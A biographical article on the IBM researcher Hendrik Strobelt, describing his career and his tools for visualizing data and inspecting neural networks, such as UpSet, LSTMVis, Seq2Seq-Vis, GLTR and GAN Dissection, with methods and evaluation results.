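# Hendrik Strobelt: career, collaborators and tools for inspecting neural networks

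## Education, posts and early work in visualization

Hendrik Strobelt is a German computer scientist at IBM Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who builds interactive software for inspecting neural networks. His field, visual analytics, combines computation and interactive graphics to help people reason about data too large or complex to read directly. He first worked on document collections, then on chemical compounds and genes, and since 2016 he has worked increasingly on neural networks, especially language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next or missing token (a word or word piece handled as one unit), given the surrounding text.

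A neural network's behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, so a developer who finds a wrong translation or an invented fact can't trace it to a faulty line of code. Explainability is the study of how to show people why a model produced an output or what it has learned. Strobelt has mostly contributed tools that let people inspect a model's internal values and, in several cases, change them and see how the output changes.

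### Posts and titles

*Found his calling*, an interview for TU Dresden (Möbius, 2026), gives most of the dates. Strobelt began computer science at Dresden in 1997 and finished in 2007 with a thesis under Michael Schröder. The university awarded him the Lohrmann medal, its highest honor for a student, according to a speaker biography from ELLIIT, a Swedish research network. He then followed Oliver Deussen, one of his Dresden lecturers, to the University of Konstanz and wrote a doctoral thesis on visualizing large document collections. The examination took place on 6 November 2012.

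In 2013 Strobelt moved to the United States for a postdoctoral post at New York University's engineering school. From 2014 to 2017 he was at Harvard, where he worked with Hanspeter Pfister of its visual computing group. He joined IBM Research in 2017. His work there includes GAN Dissection, a method for examining image generators, and Mellea, IBM software for building programs around language models.

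In March 2026 Strobelt was a Senior Research Scientist at IBM Research, Explainability Lead at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and a visiting researcher at MIT. The Watson AI Lab is a joint venture that IBM and MIT started on MIT's campus in 2017. IBM made a ten-year commitment and, more unusually for a company that funds university research, stationed its own scientists on campus to work with faculty and students. On 29 April 2026 the partners relaunched it as the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab and added quantum computing to its work on AI (Sazinsky, 2026, *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*). In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, David Cox, who leads the lab for IBM alongside MIT's Aude Oliva, explained that the lab made the change because quantum computers are becoming useful for certain classes of problem. He also expects crossovers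 with AI.

It is unclear whether Strobelt kept his explainability title when the lab was renamed. Five days after the announcement, TU Dresden's *Not afraid of new things* (2026) introduced him as alumnus of the month and a Senior Research Scientist at IBM.

Strobelt has also served on organizing committees for the visualization conference IEEE VIS and the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2020, he and Alexander Rush, a natural language processing researcher, produced MiniConf, software for holding academic conferences online.

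### The Konstanz thesis

In the abstract of his thesis, *Visualization of Large Document Corpora*, Strobelt (2012) asks how software could reduce the stacks of printed paper on an office desk. The thesis covers the whole process from extracting a file's content to interacting with a visualization of it. One chapter is about tag clouds that follow the changes in a growing collection. Other parts discuss what to show of a document when there is only room for a thumbnail, and where to put the thumbnail when its position carries meaning.

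*Document Cards*, published by Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues in 2009, deals with document thumbnails. They borrowed the idea from Top Trumps, a card game in which each card sums up an object, such as a car, with a picture and a few facts. Their program turns the PDF of a scientific paper into a fixed-size card showing the title, authors, up to four figures and key terms.

To find the key terms, the program looks at how words spread over a paper. Authors usually open a new section when they turn to a new topic. A general word therefore occurs at about the same rate throughout, while a term that belongs to one topic piles up in some sections and thins out in others. A classifier that has learned from layout and formatting finds the section headings. The program then discards verbs and stopwords and counts every remaining term section by section, keeping only terms that occur at least seven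 times. For each section in which a term appears, it works out how many occurrences an even spread would produce, and adds up the following quantity over those sections:

(observed count − expected count)² / observed count

This is a variant of the chi-squared statistic, which divides by the expected count instead. In an example from Strobelt and colleagues, a term occurs once in a 1,000-word paper, in a section of 10 words. The expected count is 0.01, so the usual formula gives a score of 98 and the modified one 0.98. With the usual formula, very short sections would have dominated the ranking. The program also doubles the counts of compound nouns such as "term extraction", since these tend to be the most specific. Of the 130 index terms that authors chose for their own papers at the InfoVis 2008 conference, 92 were compounds.

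A more common method, TF-IDF, ranks a term highly if it is frequent in one document and rare in the rest of a collection. It needs a suitable collection for comparison, and it gives low scores to terms the documents share, such as the vocabulary of graphs at a conference where many papers deal with them. Strobelt and colleagues wanted readers to see such shared themes, so they scored each paper on its own.

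To find figures, the program draws a simplified map of each page, with image pixels in one color, text in another and likely captions in a third, and scans it from top to bottom. A figure begins at the first image pixel and ends at a caption or at a line that is mostly text. The program enlarges a figure if its caption, or a sentence that refers to it, contains an important key term. A second classifier uses the distribution of colors to sort the figures into tables, diagrams, and photographs or rendered scenes. Tables are unreadable at thumbnail size, so the program leaves them out unless a paper has no other figures. It tries to include at least one diagram and one photograph or rendering, and drops any figure with less than a quarter of the largest figure's area.

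The program must then fit the figures and key terms onto the card. Packing rectangles optimally into a given frame is NP-complete, so in practice the program uses a heuristic to find a good arrangement. The heuristic also favors layouts that keep figures near their positions on the original pages. Each figure divides the space around it into smaller free rectangles. The program places the key terms one by one, starting with the most important, and centers each in the largest free rectangle that can hold it. If some terms are left over, it narrows the range of font sizes and tries again. The dominant hue of the figures becomes the background color, which makes cards easier to tell apart.

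Strobelt and colleagues laid out the InfoVis 2008 proceedings as a grid of such cards. The pictures showed at a glance how many papers dealt with graphs, and the terms distinguished papers on layout algorithms from user studies ("experiment", "human observer"). Two cards, both for theoretical papers, had only schematic diagrams and no visualizations. The evidence that cards help readers is weak. In a preliminary study, users reported browsing more efficiently and having more fun than with a PDF reader, but the paper gives no measurements.

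Cards or labels that stand for points on a map need to stay near those points, because distance shows similarity or geographic proximity. But they have width and height, so they soon overlap. *Rolled-out Wordles* (Strobelt, Spicker and colleagues, 2012) addresses this with a method based on Wordle, a popular word-cloud generator. ManiWordle, a later version of Wordle, places large words first and moves any word that collides with an earlier one outward along a spiral until it fits. The large words break up the canvas, so small ones may end up far from where they belong. *Rolled-out Wordles* keeps the spiral but places items in a different order, either along a line that sweeps across the picture or from the center outward, so that neighbors are placed at about the same time.

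Strobelt and his colleagues compared both versions with four existing methods on random layouts, 99 for each setting. They measured how far items moved, how many pairs swapped their left-right or up-down order, how well the outline kept its shape, and how much the layout grew. With square items, the new method mostly ranked in the middle. It did better with wide items, such as words, in crowded layouts, where it moved items less than any other method and preserved the outline and overall size as well as Wordle, the best of the existing methods. Two of the existing methods preserved the relative order of items better but stretched the layout. On a map of British and Irish cities, one of them stretched the whole map vertically, while the center-outward version of the new method kept the map's outer shape. The new method was about ten times slower than the fastest alternatives but still finished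 in under a second. No method worked well for labels along a diagonal.

HiTSEE, the last part of the thesis, applied these techniques to biochemistry. In high-throughput screening, researchers test up to hundreds of thousands of compounds for an effect, such as on one protein. They select the most active compounds ("hits") and look for the pieces of molecular structure responsible for the activity. Strobelt, Bertini and colleagues (2012) found in *HiTSEE KNIME* that their colleagues in chemical biology at Konstanz did most of this in spreadsheets and chose the cutoff for a hit by eye. Strobelt and Enrico Bertini programmed the prototype, and Strobelt built it into KNIME, a data-mining platform in which users connect processing steps into a workflow.

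A HiTSEE user picks a few compounds from a list ranked by activity and asks for the compounds most similar to them in structure. To compare structures, the software describes each molecule as a long string of ones and zeros, where each digit shows whether a particular molecular fragment is present. It then places molecules with similar strings close together on a plane and removes the overlaps. Each molecule appears as a circle whose size shows its activity and whose color shows whether the user picked it or the software added it as a neighbor. A small pie segment inside the circle represents a chemical property related to solubility. The software draws a bubble around each cluster and labels it with the structure that its members share.

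The biochemists tried HiTSEE on data from a completed screen for substances that block Kif18A, a motor protein involved in cell division. Starting from the 30 most active compounds, they noticed a recurring fragment, searched the library for it, and found a family of related molecules with high and low activity. This range of activity made them more confident that the fragment mattered and that the hit was not a false positive. The search missed BTB-1, the inhibitor already published from this screen, but found close relatives. A second trial, on more than 40,000 compounds tested against HIV, pointed to quinolines. The published list of confirmed hits contained related substances but no quinolines. Experts who knew the field worked through both cases, and in the Kif18A case they already knew the answer, so the trials are better evidence that the tool is usable than that it finds drugs faster.

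The team's earlier prototypes displayed the entire chemical library or large parts of it, and all of them failed. The biochemists needed help exploring the surroundings of a few compounds they already cared about, not finding a place to start. In the paper, Strobelt and colleagues advised other designers to ask whether an overview is the right goal. They also reported that the project progressed most when computer scientists and biochemists sat together and worked through an analysis.

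### UpSet and the Harvard years

The best-known result of Strobelt's time at Harvard is a type of chart meant to replace the Venn diagram for data with many overlapping sets, such as the genes that mutate in different cancer patients or the genres of a film. *UpSet* (Lex, Gehlenborg and colleagues, 2014) presented the chart, with Strobelt as third of five authors and Pfister as last.

A Venn diagram draws one outline per set and lets the outlines overlap. This becomes difficult as sets are added because an element can be inside or outside each one, so *k* sets allow 2^*k* combinations, or 2^*k* − 1 excluding elements that belong to no set. Three sets give 7 regions, which three circles can show. Six sets give 63, or 64 as Lex and colleagues count them, including the outside. According to UpSet's project history, the work was prompted by a six-set figure from *Nature* that compares the gene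 families of the banana with those of five other plants. Some of the figure's smallest regions contain the largest numbers, and a reader has to trace six winding outlines to learn which species a region belongs to.

UpSet replaces the outlines with a grid in which each set has a column and each combination of sets has a row. Dark dots mark the sets in a combination, pale dots mark the others, and a bar at the end of the row shows how many elements the combination contains. People judge lengths from a common baseline better than they judge areas. Lex and colleagues illustrate the layout with 24 characters from *The Simpsons* and the sets "school", "evil" and "power plant". The row with dark dots under "evil" and "power plant" has a bar of length two, for Mr. Burns and Smithers. Each row includes only elements that belong to exactly the marked sets, so each character appears in one row and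 the bars add up to 24.

Rows can also go in any order. Sorting by size puts the largest overlaps on top, which in the banana data means the 7,674 gene families common to all six plants. Users can instead sort by how much each overlap's size differs from what independent set membership would predict. If membership in the three *Simpsons* sets were independent, the share of characters who are evil, work at the plant and do not go to school would be 6/24 × 5/24 × 18/24, or about 3.9 percent. The actual share is 2/24, or about 8.3 percent, which is 4.4 percentage points higher. This comparison helps users avoid misreading large overlaps such as the one between comedy and drama in a dataset of 3,883 films, which is large only because both genres are and is smaller than independence would predict. In the interactive version, users can also group rows, query them, and compare attributes such as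 age or film rating across combinations.

The growth in combinations still limits UpSet to some extent. It hides empty rows by default, and UpSet's *Visualizing Intersecting Sets* recommends it for more than three and fewer than about 30 sets. Aviz's *Comparisson with UpSet*, by the developers of another tool, PAOHVis, reports that a dataset with only 13 elements but 27 sets crashed UpSet in April 2019 because it tried to create too many intersections (27 sets allow about 134 million). For two or three sets, a Venn diagram with areas drawn to scale may still be better, since most people know how to read it.

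Lex and colleagues tested UpSet in case studies with experts in cancer biology and economics. Its later history is stronger evidence of its use. *UpSetR* (Conway, Lex and Gehlenborg, 2017) brought the chart to R, a programming language for statistics. The original paper won the InfoVis conference's ten-year Test of Time Award in 2024.

In these years Strobelt also co-authored several tools for biologists, including Vials for the alternative splicing of genes, NeuroLines for the connections between neurons, and Screenit for experiments on cells. The bibliography *Hendrik Strobelt* includes these tools and a 2016 paper on the hidden states of a neural network, which are the lists of numbers that the network computes internally at each position in its input. This work produced the tool LSTMVis.

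## Tools for reading language models, with Gehrmann and Rush

Strobelt made LSTMVis at Harvard with Pfister and two researchers in natural language processing, Sebastian Gehrmann and Alexander Rush. Gehrmann earned his doctorate there in 2019, with Rush as one of his two advisers. He worked at Google and then moved to the financial data company Bloomberg, where he heads work on responsible AI, according to his GitHub profile. Rush was a professor from 2016 to 2026, first at Harvard and then at Cornell, and now works at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. The collaboration continued after Strobelt moved to IBM and by 2019 had produced two more tools: Seq2Seq-Vis, for finding faults in translation systems, and GLTR, for spotting machine-written text. Gehrmann also co-wrote the later tools exBERT and LMdiff.

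### LSTMVis

A recurrent neural network reads a text one word at a time. At each step it combines the new word with its previous hidden state to produce the next one:

h_t = RNN(x_t, h_{t−1})

Here x_t is a list of numbers that stands for word *t*, and h_t is the hidden state, another list of numbers, after the network reads that word. A recurrent language model calculates the probability of every possible next word from h_t. Anything the network retains of the earlier text must therefore be in h_t, but nobody assigned meanings to its numbers. LSTMVis takes its name from long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a recurrent design that is better at retaining information over long stretches. The LSTMVis developers use "hidden state" for both the whole list and a single number in it.

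In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) began by asking who would want to look inside such a network. They identified three roles through meetings with language researchers and computational biologists. Architects design new kinds of network and want to compare what the variants learn. Trainers, such as bioinformaticians, apply a known design to data from their own field. End users run a finished network on new data and want to know what happened when something goes wrong. The team built LSTMVis for architects and, after feedback on the first prototype, for trainers too, but left end users for later.

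Researchers had usually drawn hidden states as a heatmap, with a row for each number and a column for each word. An early prototype of LSTMVis did the same. But a heatmap makes neighboring rows look related even though their order is arbitrary, and people read values less accurately from color than from position. The finished tool draws each number in the hidden state as a line that rises and falls across the words.

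The user drags over a phrase that might illustrate something the network has learned and sets a threshold. A hidden state is "on" at a word if its value is at least the threshold, and the states that stay on through the whole phrase form a set, S₁. The user can also require these states to be off just before the phrase, just after it, or both. With the phrase "a little prince", for instance, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 removes the weaker states. Adding both conditions then leaves only the states that switch on when the phrase starts and off when it ends.

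The software then searches a body of text, typically more than a million words long, for other passages with the same states on. For each candidate, it collects S₂, the states that stay on throughout, and ranks the candidates by the size of the overlap, |S₁ ∩ S₂|. If two passages have the same overlap, the one with the smaller union, |S₁ ∪ S₂|, ranks higher because it has fewer extra states on. Passage length is a further tiebreaker.

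If the selected states are S₁ = {3, 7, 12}, passages with {3, 7, 12} and {3, 7, 12, 20} both share three states with the selection, but the first ranks higher because its union with S₁ has three members instead of four. A passage with {3, 7} ranks last because it shares only two states, even though it has no extra ones. The user sees the 50 best matches, one per row, and can color their words by part of speech or any other annotation to check whether the matches have something in common.

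As a first check, Strobelt and colleagues trained a network on an artificial language of parentheses and digits, where each digit gives the number of parentheses open at that point (the nesting level), up to four. They selected the start of a stretch at level four. Several hidden states were active there, and the matches were other level-four stretches of various lengths. This agreed with earlier findings that recurrent networks can learn to count this way.

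The team also examined a language model trained only to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", every match the tool showed was another noun phrase, though the matches began with different words. Selecting a passage that began with "has invited" brought up verb phrases. The network seemed to have learned the difference without anyone labeling phrases. The developers wrote that the tool can't confirm or refute such a hypothesis and only gives clues for further analysis. They did that analysis separately, computing S₁ for every labeled phrase in part of the corpus and projecting the results onto a plane. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into largely separate regions. This is evidence that the hidden states encode the distinction, but it doesn't establish that the network uses it to make predictions.

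Individual hidden states were rarely interpretable in ordinary text, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas. They were easier to interpret in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where a single state switched on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved. A genomics researcher who had found the tool online used it to debug his network. He noticed that one layer was using very few of its available states and that another showed artifacts from a misaligned layer.

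The line plot becomes hard to read as a whole above about 500 hidden states, and the newspaper model had 650. The team tried to thin out the lines automatically, but users found the results harder to interpret once they lost the connection to the data. Overviews of the whole dataset also revealed little, much as the biochemists who worked with HiTSEE had learned little from a map of the entire chemical library.

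The team put LSTMVis online in June 2016 and observed how people used it, rather than running a controlled experiment. About 5,600 people visited in the first week. After 300 days the site had about 19,500 page views, but only about 10 percent of visitors had tried the demo, and most of those used only the datasets from the introductory video. Around 400 programmers had starred the code on GitHub, and over 95 had copied it to make their own changes. Other research groups used the tool to study business processes and vague wording in privacy policies. The figures are good evidence that people were interested in the problem, but much weaker evidence that the tool helped many of them discover something about their models.

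### Seq2Seq-Vis

LSTMVis leaves the network as it is. Its successor added interventions, in which the user changes an internal value or an intermediate choice and sees what happens to the output. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Seq-Vis*, applied this to sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one. They cite a case in which a translation system rendered "good morning" as "attack them" and a man was wrongly arrested. With older, rule-based systems, a developer could look up which rule had misfired. A neural translation system has no such rules, but its work does fall into five stages:

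1. The encoder turns each source word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it.
2. The decoder does the same for the translation so far, using only the words already produced.
3. Attention compares the current decoder state with each encoder state and gives every source word a weight for its relevance to the next word.
4. Prediction combines the decoder state with the weighted encoder states and assigns a probability to every word of the target language.
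5. Search assembles the sentence. Always taking the most probable word can lead to a dead end, such as writing "an" and then wanting a word that starts with a consonant. Beam search therefore keeps the *K* best partial translations at each step and drops the rest.

Seq2Seq-Vis displays the last three stages directly, as weighted lines between source and target words, a list of the most probable next words at each position, and a tree of the partial translations that the search considered. A reader cannot interpret the encoder and decoder states by themselves, so the tool searches 50,000 training sentences and shows those in which the model produced the most similar states.

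The paper's main example is the German sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird" ("The longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets"). The model translated the second half as "when it gets to the streets" and left out *dunkel* ("dark"). The user checks the stages in order.

In the encoder, the training examples closest to the state for *dunkel* mostly contain that word or a variant of it, so the word seems to have been encoded correctly. The decoder's states at "gets" and "streets" resemble states from training sentences that continue with "dark", "darker" or "darkness", so they are suitable for producing the word. Attention is also correct, with a thick line linking the position after "gets" to *dunkel*. At the prediction stage, the model gives "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark". Beam search is meant to correct small mistakes like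 this by keeping the second-best option until whole sentences can be compared, but "dark" never appears among the partial translations in the tree.

Strobelt and colleagues concluded that the search was too narrow and that a larger *K* would probably have kept "dark" among the candidates. The user then clicks on "dark" in the list of next words, which forces the model to use it and continue from there, and the translation comes out right. This shows that the model could finish the sentence correctly once it had the word, but it tests the diagnosis less directly than rerunning the search with a larger *K* would have. The correction applies only to this sentence, so the developers suggest adding the case to a list of known bugs and looking for a general fix later.

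Users can also replace a source word with a similar one, type their own beginning for the translation, or redirect the attention weights. One model converted dates such as "March 21, 2000" into a standard format. After it had processed the letters "Ma", the nearest training examples were split almost evenly between March and May, and the states for the two months separated only at the letters that followed. A summarization model was sensitive to single words. When the user changed "for" to "on" in a summary of a Russian minister's call for a joint front against terrorism, the model inserted "on world leaders", which kept the sentence grammatical. Similar choices produced summaries of five to thirteen words from the same source. In a poorly trained translation model that repeated "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart", the decoder states kept returning to the same region.

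The developers worked through all of these cases themselves, and the paper has no experiment with outside users. Two months after release, the project had more than 5,500 page views and 156 stars on GitHub. Users most often asked for support for other machine-learning software. The tool was restricted because it needs a model whose internal values outside programs can read and change, and the team had to modify the translation software OpenNMT to make this possible. Strobelt and Gehrmann later developed the idea of steering a model's intermediate choices into an approach they called collaborative semantic inference.

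### GLTR

The third tool was for people who know nothing about hidden states. In 2019, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could write passages that many readers took for human work, which raised fears of mass-produced fake reviews and news. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) offered a way to check a text by eye for signs of machine writing. The name, pronounced "glitter", stands for "Giant Language model Test Room".

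The method assumes that text generators favor likely words. A generator that drew freely from its whole range of possible next words would soon write something incoherent, so most systems stick to the top of the range. Human writers use unexpected words more often, even where the next word seems obvious. GLTR therefore runs a text through a language model, the detector, and compares each actual word *x_i* with the detector's predictions *p* for that position. There are three tests:

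- Probability: *p*(*x_i* | *x*₁, …, *x*_{*i*−1}), the probability of the word given the words before it.
- Rank: the position of *x_i* when the detector's predictions are sorted from most to least probable.
- Entropy: −Σ_w *p*(*w* | *x*₁, …, *x*_{*i*−1}) log *p*(*w* | *x*₁, …, *x*_{*i*−1}), summed over all possible words *w*. It is low when the detector is sure what comes next.

Suppose a text reads "She put the kettle on the table", and before the last word the detector gives "stove" a probability of 0.6, "table" 0.3 and "floor" 0.1. "Table" therefore has rank 2. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is about 0.9, and it would be the same if the last word were "floor".

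The user pastes in a text, and GLTR colors every word by its rank in the detector's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000, and purple for anything lower. Three charts above the text summarize the tests. In a passage that the largest version of GPT-2 wrote about a herd of unicorns, no generated word was purple and very few were red. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had many more of both. The public version of GLTR used two detectors, the smallest GPT-2 and Google's BERT, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides.

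Gehrmann and colleagues measured how well the tests separate machine-written text from human text, using 50 articles from each of six sources. The machine-written ones came from GPT-2 with two settings and from Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s system for automatic sports and election reports. The human ones came from children's books, the *New York Times*, and abstracts in *Nature* and *Science*. The team trained a simple classifier on four sources, tested it on the other two, and repeated this for each combination. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen machine-written text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

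A bag-of-words classifier, which used the words in each article but not their order, reached 0.63. The share of words in each of the four color bands gave 0.87 with GPT-2 as the detector and 0.85 with BERT. The BERT score matters because people rarely know which model wrote a text. Average probability did worse, at about 0.7 with either detector, and varied widely between pairs of sources. Human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did.

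The team also tested the tool on 35 students in a university course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colors, saw a short tutorial, and then judged five more with them. Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 72.3 percent. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so always answering "fake" would have scored 60 percent, more than the students achieved without the colors. Because the colored round always came second, practice and the tutorial may account for part of the gain. Only 42 percent of the students said the interface had made them more accurate. Some noticed signs that the colors don't capture, such as GPT-2 repeating a character's name, Pérez, where a human writer would have switched to "he".

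### GLTR's tests on newer models

Researchers still use the three tests as baselines for new detectors, usually by averaging each over the text. Entropy has performed worst. In *When Less is More*, Han, Xu and Cai (2026) found that its average AUC was about 0.48 even on text from older open models, which is no better than guessing. In the same experiments, the logarithm of the rank reached 0.90 when computed with the model that had written the text, and 0.77 when computed with GPT-2 on text from other models. GLTR showed entropy alongside rank and didn't rely on entropy alone.

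Rank does much less well on text from later commercial models. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on text by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max in eight languages, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed machine text and false alarms. Rank averaged 56 out of 100 across all conditions, against about 96 for the best classifier trained on labeled examples. When the threshold allowed only 1 percent false alarms, rank fell to 39 and the classifier to 91. A detector that labeled every text human would score about 33. Both kinds of detector did worse on text that had been altered after generation. The results also depend heavily on which model wrote the text. On news articles, *DetectZoo* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 for rank with Llama 3 but only 0.67 with GPT-4o.

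A more serious problem with the probability test is that its signal can reverse. Using the open model Falcon-7B as the detector, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, measured AUCs of 0.43, 0.56 and 0.76 on three benchmarks. On text by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC was 0.03. The test separated human and machine text almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, because Falcon-7B assigned lower probabilities to the machine's words than to the human ones. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the AUC was 0.78, in the expected direction. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote a text therefore can't tell whether a high probability points to a machine or a human.

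This doesn't refute the assumption that generators favor likely words. GPT-OSS-20B may well choose words that are likely under its own probabilities but unlikely under those of a different model, which also can't see the user's request. Gehrmann and colleagues had already warned that a hidden prompt could change the statistics. Inferring one model's probabilities from another's has failed on many newer models.

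The probabilities still contain usable information. Tang and colleagues score each word twice with the same detector, once with all the preceding text and once with only the token before it. They measure how much the extra context raises the word's probability, compared with the average rise the detector predicts at that point. This brought the average AUC on the three benchmarks to 0.95. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports a similar improvement on text by Gemini 2.5 Flash, where plain likelihood scored between 0.54 and 0.70 and a method that learns from the probabilities in more detail scored about 0.98 or 0.99.

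Such methods are harder to explain to a reader than GLTR's four colors, and they still make mistakes. When Tang and colleagues set their threshold to wrongly flag 5 percent of human texts in English, their method wrongly flagged almost 12 percent of human texts in Spanish. With false alarms held to 5 percent, it detected only 37 percent of the texts by GPT-OSS-20B. Tang and colleagues advise against accusing a writer based on a detector alone. Caution is even more important with GLTR, because a page of mostly green words is now weak evidence that a machine wrote it.

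## Looking inside image generators and transformers, with Bau and Hoover

At the MIT-IBM lab, Strobelt also worked on networks that produce or classify images with David Bau, then at MIT. Bau had already developed a way to label the internal parts of image classifiers. On language models, Strobelt began working with Benjamin Hoover, an engineer trained at Duke University. According to his CV, Hoover joined IBM Research in Cambridge in September 2018.

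### GAN Dissection

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, so its output becomes more realistic.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied image generators trained without labels showing which pixels belong to a tree or a door. Each generator had learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, living rooms or conference rooms. They asked whether the generators still had internal parts for such objects, and whether those parts produced the objects or only became active alongside them. Strobelt was the third of seven authors.

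A generator builds its image layer by layer. In these models the fourth layer has 512 units, and each unit outputs an 8-by-8 grid of activations that covers the whole picture. To find out what a unit responds to, the software enlarges its grid to the size of the image and keeps the area where the activation exceeds a threshold. A separate network, trained on labeled photographs, marks which pixels of the same image show a tree, a table or one of several hundred other things. The software then compares the two areas by their intersection over union (IoU):

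IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one area

Suppose a unit is active over 100 pixels, a tree covers 120, and the two areas share 80. Together they cover 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 pixels, so the IoU is 80/140, or about 0.57. The score would be 1 if the areas were identical and 0 if they didn't overlap. The software computes it over a large sample of images, so a chance overlap in one image can't produce a high score.

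Real scores were lower than in this example. Bau and colleagues described 0.34 as high, for a unit that followed dining tables of many colors, shapes and degrees of clutter. They counted anything above 0.05 as a match if the pixel accuracy was also above 75 percent. That cutoff is low, which makes their check of the labels against human judgment important. Paid online workers described what each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator seemed to pick out. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The software had a confident label for 154 of these, and most raters accepted the label for 149. In one of the five failures, people saw mostly sofas in a unit's top 20 images, while the software found mostly ceilings in a sample of 1,000. The labels were fairly reliable for units that people could interpret, but 311 of the 512 units had no agreed meaning.

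A good match still doesn't show that a unit helps to draw the object. Bau and colleagues therefore intervened. They forced a set of units to zero, or to the average value those units have where the object is present, and let the remaining layers finish the image. The average causal effect compares the results:

δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Here x_on and x_off are the images with the units forced on and off, s is the share of the examined area that shows the object, and E is the average over images and locations. Bau and colleagues divided s by the object's usual share to compare rare objects with common ones. If trees normally cover 20 percent of the area, but 30 percent with the units on and 5 percent with them off, the effect is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.20 = 1.25.

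Most objects depend on several units at once, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to test. The software instead gives each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to intervene on it. It adjusts the weights to make the effect as large as possible, with a penalty that keeps the weights small, and selects the 20 units with the highest weights.

Switching off 20 units in the conference-room generator erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were switched off. Tables and chairs shrank or thinned out but rarely disappeared. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggested that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always contains it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a generator that spreads an object over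 more than 20 units would produce the same result.

They also switched on 20 door units at single positions in church scenes. A door appeared on buildings, most easily where there was already a window or bricks, and its size, angle and style suited the building. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. When the team traced the signal through later layers, it had less effect near trees and sky than near buildings. They couldn't explain how the later layers suppressed it.

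The most practical experiment tried to remove visual flaws from generated images. Someone looked through the ten images that activated each unit most strongly and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units associated with obvious defects. Switching them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of the statistical difference between generated and real images, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges found the repaired image more realistic than the original in 72.4 percent of comparisons, against 49.9 percent for the random units. The comparison with random units is strong evidence that the selected units caused the defects. However, the distances were measured on images chosen because they activated those units strongly, so the generator's typical output would improve less. An automatic search for bad units found only half of the 20 picked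 by hand.

### Units in a scene classifier

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, again with Strobelt as third author. A classifier works in the opposite direction from a generator, because its units respond to objects already in the picture.

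One unit in the classifier's last convolutional layer responded to airplanes, although the classifier was trained only on scene labels, such as "airfield" and "hangar". Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, a different collection of photographs. A simple threshold on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

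Researchers already had some doubt about whether such specialized units matter. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Bau and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy for each kind of scene separately.

For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The intact network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 percent accuracy. Without the four units this fell to 64.0 percent, and without the top 20 to 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed, from 53.3 to 52.6 percent, so an overall average could hide the effect. When the team kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7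 percent. The team ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different ones, so the result isn't an artifact of choosing and testing units on the same images. The pattern held for the other scenes, where removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0 percent on average.

These experiments test whether a unit that matches trees helps produce them or is only correlated with them. A unit could be active wherever there are trees because trees and some other feature tend to occur together, and examining more images could not rule that out. Changing the unit while holding the rest of the layer fixed separates the two possibilities. In the church generator, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3 percent of tree pixels across 10,000 images and left the buildings intact. The generator filled in walls and windows where the trees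 had been.

However, intervening on 20 units shows only their combined effect, not whether each one represents "tree". A small effect doesn't prove that a unit is irrelevant either, since other units may do the same job. In the kitchen generator, one unit's activation predicted large windows with 78.2 percent accuracy, yet the generator often drew windows without activating it.

Bau and colleagues used the labeled units to examine adversarial attacks, which make changes to a picture that are too small to see but cause a classifier to get it wrong. When an attack made the classifier label a ski resort as a bedroom, activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas. They also used the units in a painting program that lets the user brush a dome, door or tree onto a generated scene. Each brush activates 20 units, and the generator produces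 the pixels.

### exBERT

exBERT brought Strobelt's earlier approach to language models up to date for the transformer, the design that replaced recurrent networks in most language software. In each layer of a transformer, every token collects information from other tokens by attention. Several attention mechanisms, called heads, do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The basic version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so even a short sentence produces 144 sets of attention weights.

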